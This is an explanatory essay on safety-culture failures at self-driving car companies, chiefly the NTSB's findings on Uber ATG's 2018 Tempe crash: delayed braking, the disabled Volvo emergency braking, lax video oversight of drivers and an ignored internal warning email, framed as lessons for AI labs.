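# Safety culture failures at Uber ATG, Cruise and Tesla, and their lessons for AI labs

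## What is a safety culture, and who investigates a self-driving car crash?

Companies have tried out automated driving on public roads since the mid-2010s, and investigators have traced some of the crashes that followed partly to the companies' own decisions. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path, then dragged her as it pulled over. From 2016 on, Tesla drivers had crashes, some of them fatal, while the company's Autopilot system was steering.

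People who study AI risk now compare these companies with frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both kinds of company expose the public to a technology they do not fully understand while racing to beat rivals, and outsiders learn of its failures largely from the company itself.

### What the human does in each kind of car

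The public tends to call all of these cars "self-driving". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, criticised this habit in its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The term doesn't specify what the human has to do, which differs a great deal from car to car. Engineers use a six-level scale from the standards body SAE International. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, adopts SAE's definitions in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

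| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation of the driving task | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives, with full attention |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together in some conditions | Supervises, with full attention |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped area | Rides as a passenger within those limits |
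| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS).

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the owner remains the driver and has to watch the road the whole time. Cruise's taxi was a Level 4 vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat, and the only people who could help it were watching remotely.

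Uber's test car is hard to classify. The NTSB put its intended level at 4, but the system was unfinished, so Uber ATG paid a safety driver to sit behind the wheel. The driver had to watch the road with hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. For regulatory purposes such a car still has an ADS, because NHTSA classifies a prototype by what its makers intend it to become. In practice, the safety driver's task looked much more like a Tesla owner's. The main difference is that a company can select, train and watch the safety drivers it employs, but has far less control over its customers.

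### Automation complacency

Safety drivers and Tesla owners both have to watch a machine that rarely fails, and people are bad at this. Researchers call it automation complacency when a person monitors an automated system less well than the task demands and so misses its failures.

Most of the research the NTSB cites comes from fields other than driving. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found complacency in 1993 among people monitoring several simulated industrial systems at once, and Metzger and Parasuraman found it in air traffic control in 2001. Funk and colleagues (1999) found it in aviation crashes. The NTSB itself had found complacency in the grounding of a passenger ship, which it reported on in 1997.

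Complacency is lower when the task is simple. It also depends on how often the machine fails. The NTSB, citing Davies and Parasuraman (1982), says people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom has any. So as engineers improve an automated car during testing, the human backup gets worse at catching its failures, unless the company does something to keep that person alert.

By 2019 the NTSB had also investigated Tesla crashes in Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and in Culver City, California, in January 2018. It included driver inattention and overreliance on the automation in the probable cause of both.

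Tempe fits the pattern a little less well. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, which the NTSB described as deliberate, but the board also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Both descriptions can be true, though they point to different remedies. Discipline is the remedy if she simply chose to break a rule, but if people predictably stop paying attention after enough uneventful miles, her employer should have planned for it. The NTSB leaned towards the complacency explanation and concluded that Uber ATG had not adequately recognised the risk.

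### Safety culture and safety management systems

Whether a company plans for this depends a good deal on its safety culture. The NTSB defines safety culture as the "values, perceptions, attitudes, and competencies" of individuals and groups that reflect how an organisation approaches safety management. It concedes that no single definition exists and also quotes one from 1993 by the UK's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations. The committee called safety culture "the product of individual and group values, attitudes, competencies, and patterns of behaviour" that determine how committed an organisation is to managing health and safety, and how well and in what style it does so.

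The British definition is easier to use because it includes behaviour, which investigators can inspect, unlike attitudes. They can find out whether supervisors looked at the video from inside the car and who, if anyone, had safety as their main job, and infer the culture from those facts.

One objection to that reasoning is that almost any lapse will look like a symptom after a fatal crash, and investigators seldom examine a similar company that did not crash. The NTSB partly answers this objection by pointing to a lapse that played no part in the Tempe crash. Uber ATG applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically, although impairment of the safety driver was not a factor. A company that neglects its own rules where nothing has gone wrong probably has a general problem. The investigation could not show how common such neglect was among Uber's competitors.

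A safety management system (SMS) is the formal side of safety culture, an organisation-wide way of managing risk and checking that the controls work. The NTSB's version comes from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration promotes it, and has four parts.

Suppose a company worries that its safety drivers will look at their phones:

- Safety policy sets the rules and says who answers for them. The company bans phones at the wheel, has each driver sign the ban, and names a manager responsible for it.
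- Safety risk management asks what could go wrong and which controls are needed. Before the company cuts its crews from two people to one, somebody works out what the second person was catching and what will catch it now.
- Safety assurance checks whether the controls work. Supervisors review the cabin video every week and count how often drivers look down.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication. Drivers learn why attention fades, and know whom to tell when they notice it fading.

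A ban on phone use does little if nobody reviews the video of the drivers. At Uber ATG, the NTSB found deficiencies in all four parts of a safety management system (SMS). It named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed three company failings as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". A company can't fix such deficiencies quickly. In May 2019, Uber ATG told investigators it expected a full SMS to take four to five years to put in place.

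### Who investigates, who regulates and who gives permission

The NTSB is an independent agency, founded in 1967, that investigates accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes, but it cannot compel anyone to carry them out. It also does not assign blame or legal liability. Under its rules, its investigations have "no formal issues and no adverse parties", and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. After the Tempe crash, it made recommendations to Uber ATG, NHTSA, the state of Arizona and the association of state motor vehicle administrators, all of which were free to decline. Its criticism of Uber's safety culture was therefore a finding about causes and carried no penalty.

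NHTSA can compel companies to act. It sets and enforces the federal safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. But in 2019 it had no standards for automated driving systems, and none that required automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car by itself when a collision is near. Uber ATG broke no federal standard by switching off the factory-fitted AEB in its Volvo test cars. NHTSA invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments, but it published no evaluation of them. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California.

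Some of those gaps are slowly closing. NHTSA now has a mandate for automatic emergency braking, though *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that the agency moved to give manufacturers longer to comply. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency was starting work on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials hope to finish before President Trump's current term ends.

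NHTSA relies on its powers over defects. In November 2026 it opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA uses recall queries to check whether an earlier recall went far enough.

Traditionally, NHTSA has regulated vehicles, while states regulate drivers and decide who may drive on their roads. This division works poorly when a computer does the driving or shares it with a safety driver. The NTSB found that states' responses varied widely. As of June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles. Arizona had a few, but a company that kept a person in the car only had to meet the requirements for ordinary vehicles, so Uber ATG never submitted an application. Arizona could still stop the testing once it had begun, and eight days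 after the crash the governor ordered the state's transportation department to suspend it.

California requires much more, and a robotaxi company there must satisfy two agencies. One of them, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning public use. Even to test with a safety driver, a company must train its safety drivers, test the system in controlled conditions first, report crashes, and report each year how often the system disengaged. Testing without a safety driver also requires continuous remote monitoring.

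The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger services. According to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company must first have the matching DMV permit, and can charge for rides only once it has a deployment permit, not during a pilot programme. The CPUC approved fares for Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco in August 2023, two months before the Cruise crash.

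The two agencies decide separately, so one can let a company expand while the other restricts it. In August 2026 the CPUC let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Three months later the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It did so because the cars had driven through construction zones in a series of incidents (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

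### What companies must report

An agency can act on a crash only if it knows about it. Before 2021, NHTSA had limited sources of prompt crash reports, and these varied by company, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In June 2021, NHTSA issued the Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes. The Tempe crash and the first Autopilot deaths happened before this requirement existed. Cruise reported its 2023 crash under the order's second amendment, which took effect on 15 May 2023. The third amendment took effect in June 2025. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, describes it as significantly easing some of the duties.

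Under the current terms, a company must report a crash on a public road if its ADS or Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The 30-second window captures crashes in which the system handed back control just before impact. The company has five days to report if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For a vehicle with an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Less serious ADS crashes, mostly those with expected damage above $1,000, go into a monthly report. Level 2 systems have no monthly reporting requirement, so Tesla does not have to tell NHTSA about minor Autopilot crashes under these terms.

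The five days start when the company has notice of the crash, and a news story or lawsuit counts as notice even if the company has not verified the facts. The company writes a narrative for each report and may ask NHTSA to keep parts of that narrative confidential. If it learns something materially new about a crash in the five-day category, it must file an update by the middle of the following month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

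## Why did Uber's test car not brake for a pedestrian it had detected?

The test car's sensors first detected Elaine Herzberg, the woman who died in Tempe, 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The car was then about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and light braking would have stopped it in time. It slowed from about 45 to 39 mph before the impact, mainly because it was approaching a right turn on its planned route.

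The software did not recognize that the pedestrian was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber ATG had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second after recognizing such a danger. The car's factory-fitted Volvo system might have braked anyway, but it was off.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber ATG gave the NTSB the car's recorded data and a playback of the sensor output, which investigators used to build a timeline. They could check the speeds against the Volvo's own recorders, which matched, but they relied on Uber's data for the labels that the software gave Herzberg.

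The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
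| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, action suppression begins |
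| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Action suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The safety driver takes the wheel, which disengages the system |

The software predicted where an object would go from a goal typical of that kind of object and from the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded this history and started again. It therefore kept deleting the positions that would have shown somebody walking steadily across the road.

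The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane had the goal of travelling along that lane, and so would pass beside the car. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary, so it ignored the object unless it was directly in the car's way. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, whichever label it gave Herzberg, the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane.

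Even if the software had classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, that might not have been enough to make the car brake, because Uber ATG had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

This gap seems foreseeable. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they encountered people crossing mid-block. Uber ATG also trained its drivers to handle jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The NTSB accepted that classifying objects is difficult for any automated system, but criticised Uber for not adequately managing a limitation it should have anticipated.

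The software placed her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact but classified her as a stationary object, so it planned to pass her on the right. She was walking from left to right, and within 0.3 seconds she was fully in the car's path. The car could no longer steer around her, and the software registered an emergency.

### Action suppression

Uber ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared (m/s²; 0.71 g) or a jerk above ±5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a limit of 5 m/s³ means that the car may add at most 5 m/s² of braking each second.

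Once a situation crossed either threshold, the car withheld its planned braking for one second, a delay called action suppression. This gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the safety driver time to take over. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

If the hazard was still there afterwards and nobody had taken over, the response depended on whether the car could still avoid the collision within its limits:

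- If it could, the car braked, up to the limits.
- If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

Herzberg's case fell under the second rule. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and the data do not show whether the slowdown had begun before she touched the wheel.

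The car could brake fairly hard by itself, but only after the wait and only if braking would prevent the crash. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, the first official account, was simpler and a little misleading. It put the recognition of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and, citing Uber, described emergency braking as not enabled under computer control.

Uber ATG told investigators that it introduced action suppression because it feared the software would detect hazards that did not exist and throw the car into extreme manoeuvres. Such false alarms are a real problem. In *Reality check* (2018), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reported that a Tesla Model 3 had slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles of driving, seven of them at tree shadows. IIHS engineers considered the slowing too mild to be unsafe, but warned that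 more forceful braking could cause crashes in heavy traffic. Uber's fleet had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB did not report whether unexpected braking contributed to any of those 25 crashes.

There is a case for the one-second wait, and the NTSB said that briefly suppressing a planned motion may be reasonable in a system still under development. The rule against braking to make a crash less severe is much harder to justify by false alarms, because the software had already spent a second checking the hazard by the time the rule applied. It would then brake at up to 0.71 g if it could prevent the collision, but not if it could only reduce the severity, even though the evidence that the hazard was real was no weaker. In its formal finding, the NTSB said this rule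 increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Withholding the alert is also hard to defend, since a false alert does not make a car swerve. But an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have made little difference that night. IIHS puts a driver's best-case reaction time at about one second, which would have left about 0.2 seconds for braking. In *What's my role?*, an analysis of responsibility for AI-based systems, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) treat the late warning as a cause of the crash and trace it to Uber's inadequate risk assessment. They argue that such shortfalls shifted the burden of risk onto the safety driver. Their argument relies largely on the NTSB's findings, so it interprets the same evidence rather than adding to it.

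### How much would braking at once have achieved?

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate. All the calculations in this part are the author's arithmetic, not the NTSB's.

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph, or 19.2 metres per second, and had about 22 metres left before the point of impact. The constant deceleration needed to stop in a given distance is the speed squared divided by twice the distance:

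19.2² ÷ (2 × 22) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

That deceleration is above Uber's cap of 7 m/s², so the software classed the situation as an emergency, but it is within the car's physical limits. Tempe police determined from the car's capabilities and the friction of the road that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s². Full braking at that instant would have stopped it a metre or two before reaching the pedestrian. Brakes take time to reach full force, however, so the car would probably have used up that margin and struck her at low speed, if she was still in its path.

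If Uber had instead dropped only the one-second wait and the rule against softening a crash, the 7 m/s² cap on braking would by itself have allowed the car to slow to about 18 mph by the point of impact. But the jerk limit, which restricted how quickly braking could increase, would have removed most of that benefit. The car was already slowing at about 0.9 m/s² for its turn, and at 5 m/s³ it would have needed another 1.2 seconds to reach the cap, almost the moment it hit the pedestrian.

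| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (the limits at the time) | 31 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (the jerk limit Uber adopted later) | 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately | Stops just short |

An 8 mph reduction in impact speed would still have been worthwhile. IIHS considered a similar reduction, to 30 mph, for an alert human driver who braked late, and thought it might have raised Herzberg's chances of survival. But judging by the table, action suppression, the feature that drew most of the attention afterwards, was only part of the problem. The jerk limit had a larger effect, although it sounds like a matter of passenger comfort. Without it, the impact speed would have fallen by roughly another 13 mph.

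The two limits also determined how early the software had to recognise a hazard. At 43 or 44 mph, a car braking within both limits needs roughly 40 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about two seconds at that speed. If the software recognised somebody in the car's path less than about two seconds before impact, and the car could not steer round them, Uber defined the situation as an emergency and relied on the safety driver to stop in time.

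### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

The test car, a 2017 Volvo XC90, came standard with a collision-avoidance system called City Safety. The system could recognise pedestrians and cyclists, and it combined forward collision warnings for the driver with automatic emergency braking (AEB). It was active whenever a person drove the car but switched off when Uber's automated system took over, so the car lacked this protection while unfinished software was driving.

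Uber ATG and Volvo told investigators that Uber's self-driving system and Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) were incompatible for two reasons. Their radars worked on the same frequencies, so one system was highly likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to choose between commands if both systems sent a braking command. Volvo gave Uber ATG the access it needed to deactivate AEB automatically.

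These engineering reasons are respectable, since a car whose radars interfere with each other might brake for nothing or fail to brake at all. The NTSB described the decision as a response to technical complexities, but objected that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its capabilities. Uber's system had far better sensors than Volvo's, but in some respects it was worse at avoiding a collision. City Safety would brake to reduce the force of an impact as well as to prevent one, and Volvo's systems braked late and hard. In an IIHS track test at 31 mph, a Volvo S90 with its adaptive cruise control on braked at 1.1 g, 1.1 seconds before it would have hit a stationary target.

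### Would Volvo's system have prevented the crash?

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded, using the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle based on the video from the car. In the simulation, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the AEB braked 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

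The car could have missed her without stopping, because slowing down would have given her more time to walk clear. The stopping calculation above leaves this out. Braking 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency would also have lowered the deceleration needed for a full stop from 8.4 to about 7.3 m/s² (again the author's arithmetic).

Several of the model's assumptions favour Volvo's system. They include ideal sensors, despite the dark road and the pedestrian's dark clothes, and a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo also chose the variations, so 17 out of 20 does not mean she had an 85 percent chance of surviving. The result is also hard to reconcile with the system's specifications. City Safety worked for pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that at 1.4 seconds. The system could reduce the car's speed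 by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, which from that speed leaves an impact at around 14 to 16 mph, not under 10. The NTSB did not explain the difference.

Physical tests fill some of these gaps. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. IIHS cites a Thatcham test as evidence that the system can brake for a person walking a bicycle across the road in the dark. Simulations that assume ideal sensors reveal least about this condition. Other tests were run at lower speeds than the crash. IIHS ran its own track tests of the XC90 at 35 mph, and the European New Car Assessment Programme found that a Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up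 to 37 mph.

IIHS's chief research officer, David Zuby, concluded that the Volvo system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash". The NTSB wrote that the system might have prevented or at least mitigated it. On this evidence, the system would very likely have slowed the car and would probably have avoided the crash, though the NTSB's more cautious wording is easier to defend.

All of these estimates leave out the driver. Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. A driver who took one second to react would have had about 28 metres left and needed to brake at roughly 6.8 m/s² to stop, which the car could manage on that road (author's arithmetic). A distracted driver may well take longer, but by the same arithmetic, even reacting in 1.5 seconds and then braking fully would have cut the impact speed to about 13 mph.

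### What Uber changed in nine months

Uber ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had moved its radars to a frequency that did not interfere with Volvo's, and had worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command braking. When testing resumed, Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software drove.

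Uber ATG also changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the label changed and allowed for pedestrians who cross mid-block. The company shortened the period of action suppression step by step, checking the effect as it went, and then removed it. The car could now brake hard to make a crash less severe, and its jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document behind the final report, Uber said that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Braking at about 2.6 m/s² from that point would have been enough to stop (author's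 arithmetic), so the car would not have come near its emergency limits.

This is the weakest of the counterfactual tests, because Uber ran it on its own software and on the scenario its engineers had most reason to get right. Success on that recording doesn't establish how the software would have handled a different person on a different road, but it makes it credible that the sensors had picked up enough information and the old software failed in processing it.

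The repair of the Volvo conflict, a changed radar frequency and a priority rule, is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a simulation. It shows that engineers could resolve the incompatibility in months with the supplier's help, but not that the work would have been quick or cheap in 2017. Uber ATG did it while its public testing was halted and investigators were asking questions. The NTSB noted that Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash, but didn't specify which. The repair also doesn't show whether anyone at Uber had weighed the cost of a fix against the risk of driving without AEB, which is more a matter of the company's reviews and procedures than of its engineering.

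The false-alarm problem is less settled. Uber ATG reported no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking after it removed action suppression, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its limit in Tempe had been 45 mph, and it remains unknown whether the car would have braked for obstacles that weren't there at that speed.

The lower speed was itself a safeguard that required no new technology. At 25 mph, a car can stop in about 16 metres even under the old limits on braking and jerk (author's arithmetic). With 22 metres left, the old software would therefore not have treated the gap as an emergency or waited a second before braking. Uber ATG had set the 45 mph limit itself and could have tested on slower roads until Volvo's AEB worked alongside its own system.

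## What did Uber's organisation miss before the crash?

In March 2018, Uber ATG employed more than 1,000 people at five sites, but the NTSB found that it had no safety department, no manager whose only duty was safety, and no formal safety plan. The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no background in safety management. This person was therefore responsible for both getting test cars onto the road and judging whether they should be there.

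### Failings in all four parts of an SMS

Uber ATG had a reasonable safety policy but did not follow its drug-testing rules for Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash. The policy banned phones at the wheel, capped driving at 10 hours and required drug tests before hiring, at random and after any crash. Vasquez never took a drug test in her nine months on the job, and nobody at the company asked her to take one after the crash, even though her supervisor reached the scene soon afterwards. Uber ATG also had no fatigue policy beyond a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired drivers could go home without being disciplined.

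The failure of safety risk management did more damage. Uber ATG expected its unfinished software to make mistakes and relied on the person behind the wheel to catch them. By the time of the crash, the software delayed hard braking, Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off, and there was no second person in the car. The company had a reason for each decision, but all three increased its dependence on one person's attention. The NTSB found the company's risk assessment procedures inadequate, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone at Uber ATG had considered the three decisions together.

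The NTSB's criticism seems weakest on safety promotion. Uber ATG explained the phone ban in the first week of training and printed it in a policy booklet, but did not follow the usual industry practice of having drivers sign it separately. Vasquez would have learned nothing new from signing it, since she had completed three weeks of training and the NTSB itself ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), a long feature based on interviews with Vasquez and former colleagues, reports that the Tempe garage also had a poster of a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait".

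For safety assurance, Uber ATG relied on cameras in the cars and on drivers' reports about themselves and each other.

### The camera checks

The Tempe centre had 40 test cars, 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors. A camera in each car filmed the driver, so Uber ATG could have found out who was using a phone, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely watched the video. The company described its spot-checks as random, but conceded that they were infrequent and usually followed a reported rule violation.

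Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber ATG caught 18 drivers violating the phone ban this way. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissal for using a phone at the wheel. These cases can't be used to estimate how common phone use was, because the company kept records only of checks that found an infraction, so the total number of checks is unknown. But managers knew before the crash that the ban alone did not keep drivers off their phones.

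Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed video of Vasquez. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The reward was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager could judge without seeing her drive.

The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the operator spent 34 percent of her last trip looking at her phone and glanced at it 23 times in the final three minutes. Ten minutes of video from that trip would very probably have revealed her phone use. Each supervisor had about 16 drivers, so watching ten minutes of each driver every week would have taken less than three hours (author's arithmetic). Earlier checks are less certain to have caught her, because the NTSB did not describe her behaviour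 on previous shifts.

According to Wired, supervisors had busy schedules and a fast-growing number of miles to oversee. One also said that managers did not want drivers to feel spied on. The motive was decent, and drivers liked being trusted. But Uber ATG therefore relied on drivers to report themselves and each other, even though few people could see what a driver did alone in a car at night.

The company also gave drivers a reason not to report their own mistakes. Adam Caplinger, a safety driver in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. Managers then found video of him still typing after the car had moved off, and fired him. They were following their own rules, but any colleague who heard the story would have learned that reporting a mistake could get them fired.

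### From two people to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. The person in the driver's seat watched the road and called out obstacles and signs. The person in the passenger seat used a laptop to check whether the software had detected them and to log its mistakes.

Uber ATG merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. It told the NTSB it did so because a new dashboard tablet had made logging simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and because using one person per car allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had begun her training in the logging role and switched to working alone on 25 October.

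Employees gave Wired other explanations. Some understood that the technology was improving, and others that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. Uber says cost was not a factor. This is hard to reconcile with the company's second reason, because running more cars with the same staff makes each mile cheaper whatever the motive. Uber ATG may have been short of trained people rather than money.

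The NTSB agreed that the tablet made logging easier, but said the driver now had to look away from the road to use it. The company had also lost a second person who might spot a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention. Uber ATG dismissed Flavio Beltran, a Tempe driver who had designed the "It Can Wait" poster, for photographing a plane's contrail. He and Caplinger both told Wired they would not have taken their pictures with a colleague in the car. Both men had lost their jobs and had reason to blame the company, but their claim is plausible, since few people would stream a show with a co-worker in the next seat. A count of phone violations before and after the switch would be better evidence, but the NTSB gives only a total for a period that covers both.

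Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, told Wired that a solo driver would typically test only more mature versions of the software, and that his colleagues in training were "very uneasy". Landsberg thought the managers were themselves suffering from automation complacency, and had decided the cars needed less watching because they seemed to be doing well. But at least one manager thought the cars were doing badly.

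### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber ATG, Jon Thomason, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. The NTSB's report does not discuss the email. The public learned of it that December, when *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (The Information, 2018) published the text.

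Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the safety driver's behaviour or the technology. A car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and the fleet was hitting something every 15,000 miles. He wrote that several drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained, and that drivers were rarely dismissed for repeated driving infractions.

Miller also described particular incidents, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. One car drove along a sidewalk for several metres. Another avoided a crash only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved out of its way. Senior managers left the logs of such events unread for days or weeks. Miller, who had previously worked at Waymo, wrote that he would not have been surprised if Waymo had grounded its whole fleet for weeks after something like the sidewalk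 incident.

Miller's account warrants some caution because he sent the email just before leaving for another job, and by the time it became public he was working for a self-driving truck company led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired. But he wrote it before the crash, so hindsight did not influence it. Gizmodo reported that The Information had corroborated his claims with 15 former and five current Uber employees.

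Miller's figures are roughly consistent with each other. Uber boasted of driving 84,000 miles a week in late 2017. At one collision per 15,000 miles, that would mean five or six collisions a week (author's arithmetic), and he reported three or four damaged cars a week for February. Both rates are far above the two or so crashes and incidents a month that the NTSB counted in autonomous mode. Miller was probably including minor scrapes and damage that happened while a person was driving. If so, his evidence was more about the quality of the drivers and their supervision than about the software.

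He proposed that Uber:

- cut the fleet by up to 85 percent
- put a second person back in every car
- stop testing after any accident and review even minor incidents immediately
- let anyone on the project, including safety drivers, ground the fleet over a safety problem
- give more staff access to the incident database.

The BBC, Wired and the technology publisher Packt each reported some of these proposals.

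Gizmodo reported that none of the recipients replied to Miller, though his superior told him the team would look into the matter. After the email became public, Uber said its team was focused on returning to the road "safely and responsibly". *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Uber also said its internal safety review, which took place after Herzberg's death, had included the information in the email.

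Five days was enough time for Uber to stop testing, which it did within a day of the crash, though not enough to retrain hundreds of drivers or find a second person for every car.

### Was the driver or the company the cause?

Critics think the NTSB should have named Uber ATG's failings as the probable cause of the crash and Vasquez's inattention as a contributing factor, rather than the reverse.

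In *Death By Uber 4*, Green gives the most detailed argument that Vasquez's inattention was a predictable result of Uber ATG's choices. Drawing on the NTSB's own account of automation complacency, he points out that the company had her drive the same route over and over. Uber ATG had months and ample resources to prevent the crash, while she had a few seconds. Green suspects that the NTSB uses "probable cause" as a technical term for the last event that could have changed the outcome, which almost always points to the person at the controls. However, he thinks Herzberg's decision to cross in front of the car was probably the major cause of her death, since she could have waited as long as she liked.

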